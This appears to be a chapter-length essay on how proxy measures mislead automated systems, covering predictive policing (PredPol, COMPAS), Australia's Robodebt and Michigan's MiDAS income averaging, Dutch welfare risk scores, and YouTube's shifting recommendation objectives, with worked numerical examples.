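Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the algorithm on burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Some of the researchers were founders of PredPol. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst marked small boxes on separate maps, and officers received one of the two maps at random. Both maps had the same format, so the officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen the boxes.

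In one division the researchers also checked each method's forecasts on days when officers were not using them. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of the target crimes and the analyst's 2.1 percent. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent with the analysts'. Only the algorithm's reduction was statistically significant by itself, and Brantingham and Mohler, who worked on the trial, write in their later paper with Valasik that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that it was larger than the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to programme evaluations, therefore overstates the result when it presents the 7.4 percent as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

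The trial also gives some evidence about feedback. The algorithm kept returning to the same places, with 62 percent of its boxes in the same division still there 30 days later. But when officers patrolled the boxes, the share of recorded crime inside them fell from 4.7 percent (46 of 986 crimes) to 3.9 percent (38 of 981). A feedback loop driven by discovered crime should have raised that share. The drop is small enough to be chance, and the trial lasted only eight months in that division, so this is weak evidence against such a loop at most.

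Brantingham and colleagues examined arrests in the same trial. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, but the boxes also had more crime on those days. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5 percent against 14.9 percent on analyst days.

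This is reassuring about the switch from analysts to software, but it is little evidence that either is fair. If the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, an algorithm that led to equally biased ones would pass the test. The paper acknowledges this, and that it has no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It says that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department applies the method to arrests or to crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. That would cover the drug records in Lum and Isaac's simulation, so the two studies conflict less than the dispute suggests.

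### How often the predictions came true

Independent audits came later, after journalists at The Markup, an American news site, found PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021) analysed 38 jurisdictions and found that the predictions fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. It also reported the company's defence that software which uses no race data cannot violate civil rights in the way other tools might. In the 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction.

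The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers the Plainfield data. Such forecasts are usually hard to audit because the vendor can say that a patrol deterred the predicted crime. But Plainfield's officers hardly used the software, and the journalists excluded the 129 predictions where a patrol had visited the predicted area. They counted a prediction as correct if police later received a report of the right type of crime at the right place and time.

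Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6 percent) were correct. For burglary, the success rate was 0.1 percent. Low rates were partly unavoidable because the software made 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the types it was predicting. Even if one prediction had matched each crime, only about 1.4 percent of predictions would have been correct.

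A better measure is the share of crimes that the software anticipated, which was still poor at 34 out of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup judges this slightly better than picking places at random, and notes that any officer who knows the city would also notice where crime clusters. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which has stopped using the software, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make much the same predictions from experience. The audit also had to rely on reported crime, so a correct forecast of an unreported burglary would count as a miss.

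### COMPAS and re-arrest

Courts use recidivism scores when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than White ones. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Later research proved that a score cannot in general be calibrated and also have equal error rates for both groups when their recidivism rates differ.

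Fogliato and colleagues point out that much of this debate treats re-arrest as if it were reoffending. Suppose for simplicity that every reoffender commits one new offence and that police never arrest the wrong person. Let M be re-arrest, G reoffending, *s* the score and *a* the chance that an offence leads to an arrest. Then

P(M | s) = P(G | s) × a

Fogliato and colleagues found that police made an arrest in 54 percent of recorded simple assaults in and around Nashville, but in only 26 percent in Memphis. If a score correctly predicts a 20 percent chance of re-arrest in both cities, the chance of reoffending is 37 percent in Nashville and 77 percent in Memphis. A score that is perfectly calibrated on re-arrest is therefore badly calibrated on reoffending, which is another case of label choice bias.

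As with health costs, an extra predictor can make such a score worse. Adding a person's city to the model would make its re-arrest predictions more accurate, but people in Memphis would look safer only because the police there catch fewer offenders. Many tools also use a person's arrest record as a predictor. According to Fogliato and colleagues, that record understates past offending most for frequent offenders, who are less likely to be arrested for any one crime.

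### How well arrests track offending

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by validating scores only on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. National surveys provide some support for this, since the racial mix of offenders whom victims describe roughly matches that of people arrested for violent crimes. In a 2018 study, Beck and Blumstein concluded that such arrests could be an almost racially unbiased proxy for offending. But Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences.

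They then tested the claim about violent crime on about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
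| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gaps for murder and rape are small. For robbery and assault, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, so arrests understate offending by Black people relative to White people, whereas drug arrests overstate it.

Much of the gap comes from differences between cities. In Memphis, 89 percent of recorded simple-assault offenders were Black, compared with 57 percent in and around Nashville, and Memphis police made far fewer arrests. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Detroit had the same effect on the figures for Michigan. The paper suggests that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but its data cannot distinguish between these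 explanations.

Once the researchers controlled for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining link between race and arrest was weak for assault and somewhat stronger for robbery. It changed direction in some subsets, such as simple assaults with Black victims. The study covers only crimes known to the police, and the 16 states may not represent the country. Even so, it shows that arrest can be an unreliable label for individuals when the overall racial balance is roughly accurate. Differences between offences may matter more than differences between races. Police make an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded rapes, so a score trained on arrests may underestimate the danger from sex offenders and lead courts to treat them too leniently.

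### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Geolitica, PredPol's successor, had left the market by then. It planned to close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the source code of Geolitica's prediction model, so the results from Los Angeles and Plainfield do not directly apply to the replacement.

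Police are still trying new forecasting tools. According to the Ukrainian news article *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* from 24 Канал, researchers at the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began piloting a system in February 2026 that forecasts crime patterns and helps to place patrols in real time. But much of the newer investment goes into investigating crimes. In June 2026 the British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop and test AI for police in England and Wales. One of its early examples is software that cut the review of 800 hours of video in a kidnapping case to about three hours. An investigator can check a video match against other evidence, which is much harder to do with a forecast.

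Other systems select people who are not suspected of any particular crime. In September 2026 Techdirt described a 404 Media investigation into "predictive policing" units at the US Border Patrol. These units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and tell local police which drivers may be worth stopping and searching. If the units judge their predictions by what the searches find, they will learn nothing about the drivers who were not stopped, just as a department that patrols only one district learns nothing about the others.

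## Averages and risk scores in place of proof of debt or fraud

Benefit agencies try to recover overpayments and penalise fraud. Both require facts about one person in one period, such as what she earned in the fortnight for which she claimed. Those facts are slow and expensive to collect. Cheaper substitutes include a tax office figure for a whole year's income and a risk score based on how often similar people have broken the rules. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands went wrong by treating such statistics as facts about an individual.

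Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system applied fixed rules that officials had chosen, rather than machine learning. The Dutch risk scores came from models that learned from data.

### How averaging creates a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on her actual income each fortnight, but the tax office knew only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, describes how Robodebt spread this total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared.

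Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefit. Her income for the year is A$13,000, so averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight. To keep the rules simple, suppose too that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. At an income *y* of A$100 or more, the benefit due is

B(y) = 600 − 0.5(y − 100)

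She earned nothing while she was on benefit, so she correctly received A$600 a fortnight. But B(500) is A$400, so averaging produces a false overpayment of A$200 for each benefit fortnight, or A$2,600 in all.

Suppose a man earns A$500 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for the same 13 fortnights and declares no income. His tax record shows A$13,000, the same as hers. The proxy M, the debt calculated from averaged income, is A$2,600 for both, while the true debt G is zero for her and A$2,600 for him. More careful arithmetic cannot distinguish the two cases, because the yearly total does not show when each person earned the money, but a few payslips would.

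Averaging income gives the right answer for people with steady earnings. Australia's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent amount each fortnight over exactly the period the employer had reported. The source for this is the overview of the report by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Many people on benefits don't meet that condition. Students are especially unlikely to meet it because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, writes Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the commission, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He had warned about averaging in 2017 and recalled thinking that the government could not possibly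 have done it, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

### Robodebt

Australia had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The Department of Human Services picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give more specific pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

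Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, removed most of those steps. The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Recipients had to go online and explain the difference between the two records. If they did not, or if their explanation failed, the software averaged the employer's figure and the department claimed the resulting debt, often with a 10 percent penalty. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

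According to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, many people had little chance of answering the department's letters well. The scheme reached back about five years, but the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months. Its staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and correctly confirmed their total income for the year, without any warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

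Centrelink, the department's benefits service, sent eight letters to Deanna Amato's old address and raised a debt of A$2,754 without ever speaking to her. She first heard of it when the government took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019). Victoria Legal Aid took her case to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded. With both sides' consent, the court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income that a debt existed. The government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

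In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned officials that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals later set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department dealt with those cases individually and otherwise ignored the decisions.

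The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia. The Royal Commission had given slightly lower totals. The government claimed the A$1.763 billion without adequate proof, but people may have owed some of it, since the court's compensation scheme has a category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum recovered.

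In 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money it had recovered and cancel the remaining debts. A settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, which became the basis for new allegations that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million in further compensation. People who made repayments on debts that averaging had created or inflated can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment. Close relatives and partners who suffered psychiatric illness because of a person's death can also claim if a robodebt contributed to that death. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026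 and March 2027, but Services Australia does not expect individually assessed payments to begin until mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS used "logic trees", branching rules that the agency supplied to the software company.

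One of MiDAS's practices was to spread a claimant's wages for a quarter evenly over its weeks. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in an earlier opinion that this happened even when the claimant had truthfully reported no income for some of those weeks. If a man earned $5,200 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job, MiDAS would assign him $400 a week, including for the eight weeks when he had no work.

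That was the same mistake Robodebt made, but MiDAS also made findings of fraud. An overpayment is fraud only if the claimant meant to deceive, and the software could not judge intent. The agency used silence as a proxy for it. MiDAS sent out a questionnaire, and anyone who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper received a default finding of intentional misrepresentation. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment.

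Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, did not answer a questionnaire on her online account. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters on the account unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. Ignoring those messages was careless, but it was very weak evidence that she had lied about leaving her job more than two years earlier.

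In 2016 the agency worked with the US Department of Labor to review 22,427 fraud findings, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 were not fraud. This is the source of the well-known 93 percent error rate, which applied to cases the computer had decided automatically (Associated Press, 2017). A larger review then covered 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. The table gives the results from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

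| Original finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversals total about 44,000, or 70 percent of the cases. The agency says that in most of these cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It had an interest in presenting its errors this way. Still, the 93 percent figure is the rate of unsupported fraud findings, not the share of claimants who had received the correct amount.

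In an interim report on cases where staff had been involved, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72 percent of reversals to averaging quarterly wages, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed fraud findings based on averages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown. Employers often would not, so some of the reversals mean only that the agency could not prove its case.

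The lower reversal rate in the second row suggests that investigators caught some mistakes, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Staff who made fraud decisions also used the same logic trees as the software, and human involvement is a weak safeguard if the person has to follow the rule that caused the error.

Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. A $20 million settlement for people harmed by MiDAS came nearly nine years after the events (University of Michigan, 2024).

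### Most flagged people can be innocent

Automatic accusations would have been unsafe even with a better predictor. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a risk score flags 80 percent of the 1,000 who do and 5 percent of the 99,000 who don't. That gives 800 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so only about 14 percent of the people flagged have committed fraud.

Let *p* be the share of claimants who commit fraud (the base rate), *d* the share of those whom the score flags, and *a* the share of honest claimants whom it flags. The chance that a flagged person has committed fraud is

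P(fraud | flag) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

With *d* at 80 percent and *a* at 5 percent, the result depends heavily on the base rate.

| Base rate of fraud | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

The Royal Commission heard evidence that fraud in Australia's welfare system was minuscule. If so, the upper rows are the realistic ones. Good calibration would not solve the problem either, because 86 of every 100 people with a perfectly calibrated score of 14 percent are honest.

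The same score can be very useful for deciding which claimants to check. If the agency checked 5,750 claimants at random, it would expect to find about 58 cases of fraud. If it checks the 5,750 the score flags, it finds 800, about 14 times as many for the same work. The 4,950 honest people flagged still face the burden of an inquiry, but the agency does not take their money because of a score.

The base rate also changes as an agency moves down a list ranked by suspicion. Australia's old procedure concentrated on the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year, and the commission thought these had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money. Robodebt then pursued the rest, where real overpayments were presumably rarer or smaller. Even a reasonable test would therefore have produced a higher proportion of false alarms there than among the most suspicious files.

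### Risk scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose childcare benefit applications for closer checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Investigators also treated the clients of suspect childcare agencies as a group. Many parents had to repay their entire allowance over minor errors, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, because the all-or-nothing repayment rule applied however a family's file was selected.

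Rotterdam trained a machine-learning model on earlier investigations of welfare recipients and used it to decide whom to investigate again. The training data covered only people investigators had chosen to examine, so it had the same weakness as arrest records used to measure crime. Journalists who later obtained the model found that being a woman, being a parent or lacking fluent Dutch could raise a person's score. The city had stopped using the model in 2021.

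Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, for new welfare applications. In early tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, so the developers reweighted the training data and narrowed the gap. In a live pilot the bias reappeared in a different form, and the model wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it. The pilot suggests that a bias correction made on old data may not hold for new applicants. Equal error rates would also have solved only part of the problem, because they distribute wrong flags more evenly without making a flag any better as proof.

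Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, argues that fraud-detection systems around the world are opaque "black boxes" shaped by historical biases against the poor. That description fits the Dutch scores better than it fits Robodebt, which needed only division and subtraction. Australians could not understand their debts because the notices did not explain the calculations.

### Proxy, burden of proof and savings target

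The woman in the Australian example would not have had a false debt if the department had used her actual pay for each fortnight, because there would have been no discrepancy to explain. She could also have avoided it if the department had kept averaging but followed its old procedure, under which the A$2,600 would have been a reason for an officer to contact her and, if necessary, her employer. The faulty proxy did so much damage because the department had also reversed the burden of proof, so that a person who could not disprove a debt was treated as owing it.

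The department defended this arrangement in 2018, telling the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, that averaged income was the best available evidence and that it used averaging only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide something better. But in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people had made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would be averaging most people's incomes. Its defence would be fair for someone who had received the letter, understood it and kept her payslips, but many of those who would have their incomes averaged had moved or thought their dealings with Centrelink were over.

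Savings targets help to explain why Robodebt went ahead anyway. The 2015 budget forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, most of it from Robodebt. The forecast depended on dealing with recipients online and keeping staff out of the process. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* quotes the commission's conclusion that the removal of human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did". The forecast was badly wrong because officials had overestimated the number of debts and their average size. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the commission, read out the commission's estimate, made before the 2026 settlement, that the scheme had cost A$971 million in total and left the Commonwealth about A$565 million worse off.

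The evidence about motives in Michigan is more mixed. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state therefore had something to gain, but this does not prove that anyone wrote the rules to fill the fund. The consulting firm CSG had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. It also recommended spreading earnings over time when the employer had not replied and the claimant had given no credible figures. But CSG wanted an examiner to review each decision the software recommended, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that it had not advised a purely automated system.

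Agencies have good reason to match data if a person then investigates the mismatches. People with irregular hours find it hard to declare their earnings correctly, and some receive too much. In Michigan, reviewers upheld 56 percent of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. Agencies can find such cases with little effort by comparing records, and Australia did so for years without using averages alone to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people.

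The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked for legal advice on the data exchanges between the tax office and the benefits agency and for better governance of them, but it did not recommend ending data matching. For automated government decisions, it wanted a clear route to review, a plain explanation of the process and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. By then, Michigan had returned fraud decisions to trained staff, who contact the claimant or the employer when they need more information.

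## How YouTube changed what its recommendations optimize

YouTube has changed what it optimizes several times without a court order, whereas Australia and Michigan gave up their proxies only after lawsuits and outside reviews. According to YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*, its goal G is to help people find videos that they want to watch and "that will give them value". Recommendations appear on the home page and in the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video, and they lead to more viewing than searches or subscriptions do.

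The proxy M was first the number of views, then the time people spent watching, and later the time they spent watching videos they rated highly. Suppose a viewer wants to see a boxing match and YouTube can recommend four videos. An impression is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail, the still image people click on. The figures in this example are invented.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes watched per click | Minutes watched per impression | Share of minutes rated 4 or 5 stars | Highly rated minutes per impression |
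|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the fight, with the knockout as its thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.005 |
| Footage of the fight | 40 | 8 | 0.32 | 90% | 0.29 |
| Rambling gossip about the boxers | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.18 |
| False claim that the fight was staged | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | 95% | 0.38 |

The viewer wanted the footage, but none of the three proxies ranks it first. Ranking by clicks puts the chat first, ranking by watch time puts the gossip first, and ranking by highly rated time puts the false claim first. YouTube ran into these problems in roughly that order.

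### From views to watch time

In 2008 YouTube's home page showed the most-viewed videos, and few people watched them. In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system designed to maximize views. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director who joined that year, told the magazine Businessworld that views rose a lot and the team was happy until it looked at individual visits. One viewer searching for a boxing match had clicked on four videos before he reached the fight. The thumbnails suggested footage of the match, but the videos showed people talking about it. Each of those clicks counted as a view, so the system could increase views by making the fight harder to find.

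Some uploaders exploited this. The "Reply Girls" posted responses to popular videos, using thumbnails that showed their cleavage, and copied the popular videos' tags (descriptive keywords) so that YouTube would list their responses alongside. Even if a viewer left after four seconds, the video gained a view. In a WNYC Studios radio interview, Goodrow said that YouTube's next change was not just a reaction to the Reply Girls and that his team had been working on it since the previous year.

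In March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched over those they only clicked on. Views fell by almost 20 percent in a day, as the company had expected. Watch time rose immediately, and Tandon reports that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear.

The fall in views suggests that many of the old clicks had not led to videos people wanted to watch. The rise in watch time is weaker evidence that viewers were better off, because a system that starts optimizing a number will usually raise it. In its 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that more watching also creates more opportunities for revenue. But a viewer who watches twenty minutes of gossip and regrets it also adds to watch time and revenue.

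YouTube's post mentions that some creators soon shortened their videos so that viewers would finish more of each one, while others lengthened theirs to collect more watch time. The company replied that neither tactic would necessarily work, because it was optimizing the length of the whole viewing session and people abandon a video that drags. That reasoning holds for heavy padding, but if light padding raises the average viewing of the fight footage from 8 minutes to 9, its watch time per impression rises from 0.32 to 0.36 minutes, even if most viewers would have preferred the shorter version. The post gives no figures on how many creators lengthened their videos, so it is evidence of the incentive but not of its effect on the site.

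### How the 2016 model estimated watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system with two neural networks. The first picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and the second ranks them, mainly by expected watch time per impression.

The ranking network adapts logistic regression, a standard method that could estimate the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without one. YouTube changed how much each example counts in training. An impression without a click counts once, and an impression with a click counts in proportion to the time the person then spent watching. With N impressions, k clicks and watch times Tᵢ, the odds become

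odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k) = (ΣTᵢ / N) × 1 / (1 − k/N)

The first factor on the right is the average watch time per impression, and the second is close to 1 when clicks are rare. For the fight footage, 1,000 impressions produce 40 clicks and 320 minutes of viewing. The odds are 320/960 = 0.33, close to the true average of 0.32 minutes per impression.

The approximation fails when clicks are common. A blog post, *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, tests it on simulated data. With one click per thousand impressions, the estimate matched the true average almost exactly. When half of the impressions led to a click, the estimate was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3.

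Covington and Adams knew that watch time was a proxy. They write that they "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction". YouTube already had like buttons and surveys, but Covington and Adams trained the network that picks candidate videos on completed views because there were vastly more of them than likes or survey responses.

YouTube's engineers also found that accurate predictions can make bad recommendations. If a viewer has just searched for Taylor Swift, a model given that search will predict that the viewer is about to watch one of the results. That is probably right, but a home page that repeats the viewer's last search performs very poorly. The engineers therefore removed the order of searches from the model's input.

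### Adding what viewers say

Watch time counts every minute of viewing equally. In YouTube's 2021 post, an employee who had worked on the recommendations for over a decade admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) quotes a spokeswoman who said the company had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". It measured satisfaction using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

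In the surveys, people give a video they have watched one to five stars. YouTube counts the time spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. In the invented example, this moves the footage ahead of the gossip.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019) describes a ranking model that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The predictions share parts of one network, but each can weight those parts differently, because what makes people click may not be what makes them press "like". The model also corrects for selection bias in its data. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so without a correction the model would learn from its own earlier rankings, much as crime-forecasting software can learn from the patrols it directed.

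A ranker then has to turn its predictions s₁, …, sₖ into a single score. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, give a typical formula:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The weights determine how many minutes of viewing count as much as one like. Elfrink (2019), in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, notes that the paper on the 2019 ranker does not define the exact objective. Outsiders therefore know that the ranker considered satisfaction, but not how much weight it gave it.

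Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work. The company used such metrics to decide how to pay staff and build software, so the definition mattered beyond recommendations.

### Who answers the surveys

Google researchers have published two papers on predicting survey answers. Neither names YouTube as the platform, but Wu and colleagues say that YouTube's main measure of satisfaction is similar to one in an earlier version of the second paper.

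*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that surveys provide information that watch time doesn't. In more than two million rated interactions, people who had watched the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings. But only about one interaction in thousands has a rating, so a model has to predict the rest from each person's history, the item and the context. In a live test, recommendations based partly on these predictions increased likes and reduced dislikes, although the system had not optimized for either.

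YouTube checks its model by comparing the model's predictions with survey answers held back from training. This is a sensible test of prediction, but it has the same limit as the check on health-care costs: it only compares a model's output with the label it was trained to predict. It can't show how people who ignored the survey would have answered.

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, reports a survey response rate of about 2 percent and finds that more satisfied users were more likely to respond. Suppose 80 percent of 1,000 music video viewers are satisfied and 3 percent respond, while 40 percent of 1,000 news viewers are satisfied and 1 percent respond. The survey would collect 30 answers from the music viewers, 24 of them favourable, and 10 from the news viewers, 4 of them favourable. Measured satisfaction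 would be 28 out of 40, or 70 percent, when the true figure across both groups is 60 percent.

To correct for this, the researchers predict each person's chance of responding and weight every answer by the inverse of that chance. In the example, the favourable answers count as 24/0.03 + 4/0.01 = 1,200 people out of 2,000, which is the correct 60 percent. In a live test, the method reduced unsatisfying experiences, most clearly among people who seldom answer surveys. But the method can correct only for differences in response rates that the model can predict from its data. If satisfied news viewers answer more often than dissatisfied ones who look the same in the data, the estimate will still be too high. The researchers also capped the weights to keep the estimates stable, which leaves some of the bias in place.

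Even if everyone answered, a rating given after viewing would cover only one video. A person might give five stars to each of ten videos and still wish she had stopped after the third. She also can't rate the better videos that YouTube never showed her.

Ratings also depend on who the audience is. Bergen and Shaw cite Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, who found over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Protests can make ratings too low, as when viewers organised mass dislikes of YouTube's 2018 review of the year over the company's policies.

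### Limits on borderline videos

In its 2021 post, YouTube concedes that someone may be "very satisfied" by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it does not want to recommend them. In the invented example, the viewer's rating put the false claim about the fight first. The viewer may have honestly reported what they felt, so a better survey would not solve this problem.

The company therefore added limits that override the ranking. It had kept racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011 and demoted tabloid material from 2015. In 2019 it began demoting harmful misinformation and "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, intolerant or potentially harmful, and a model trained on their judgements classifies videos across the site. According to a January 2022 copy of YouTube's explainer on recommendations,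 the site may still recommend a borderline video to people who subscribe to the channel.

YouTube reports that these changes caused a 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. According to a YouTube fact sheet, the company had extended the changes to every market where it operated by March 2021, and it aims to keep views of borderline videos from such recommendations below 0.5 percent. The 70 percent figure depends on which videos YouTube classifies as borderline. If YouTube uses the same model to demote and count these videos, it will neither demote nor count conspiracy videos that the model misses.

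The company also argues that it has no commercial reason to promote such content. When it demoted tabloid-type material, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. If that comparison was sound, ranking videos by engagement had been reducing engagement overall, perhaps because the material made people less likely to return. But tabloid gossip is not misinformation, so this is only indirect evidence about conspiracy videos.

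YouTube adds that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. This doesn't settle whether flat-Earth videos are less engaging, because views also depend on how often the site recommends a video. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) argues that conspiracy theories tend to attract above-average engagement because they are novel and provocative. A fair test would compare how people respond when YouTube shows them both kinds of video equally often.

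### What outside audits found

Many independent audits use sock puppets, automated accounts that watch a chosen series of videos and record what YouTube recommends next. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) reviews several, and their results conflict. In one, recommended videos led accounts away from radical content and towards mainstream news, although research on recommended channels found that these led to more extreme channels. Hussein and colleagues found that videos promoting conspiracy theories, such as those about 9/11, led to more misinformation among the top five recommendations. Tomlein and colleagues later repeated that audit and found that the recommendations on 9/11 had become worse.

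These results are compatible with YouTube's figure of a 70 percent fall, which is a total for all American viewers. Very few of them behave like an account that watches one conspiracy video after another, so the total can drop sharply while the recommendations for such an account get worse.

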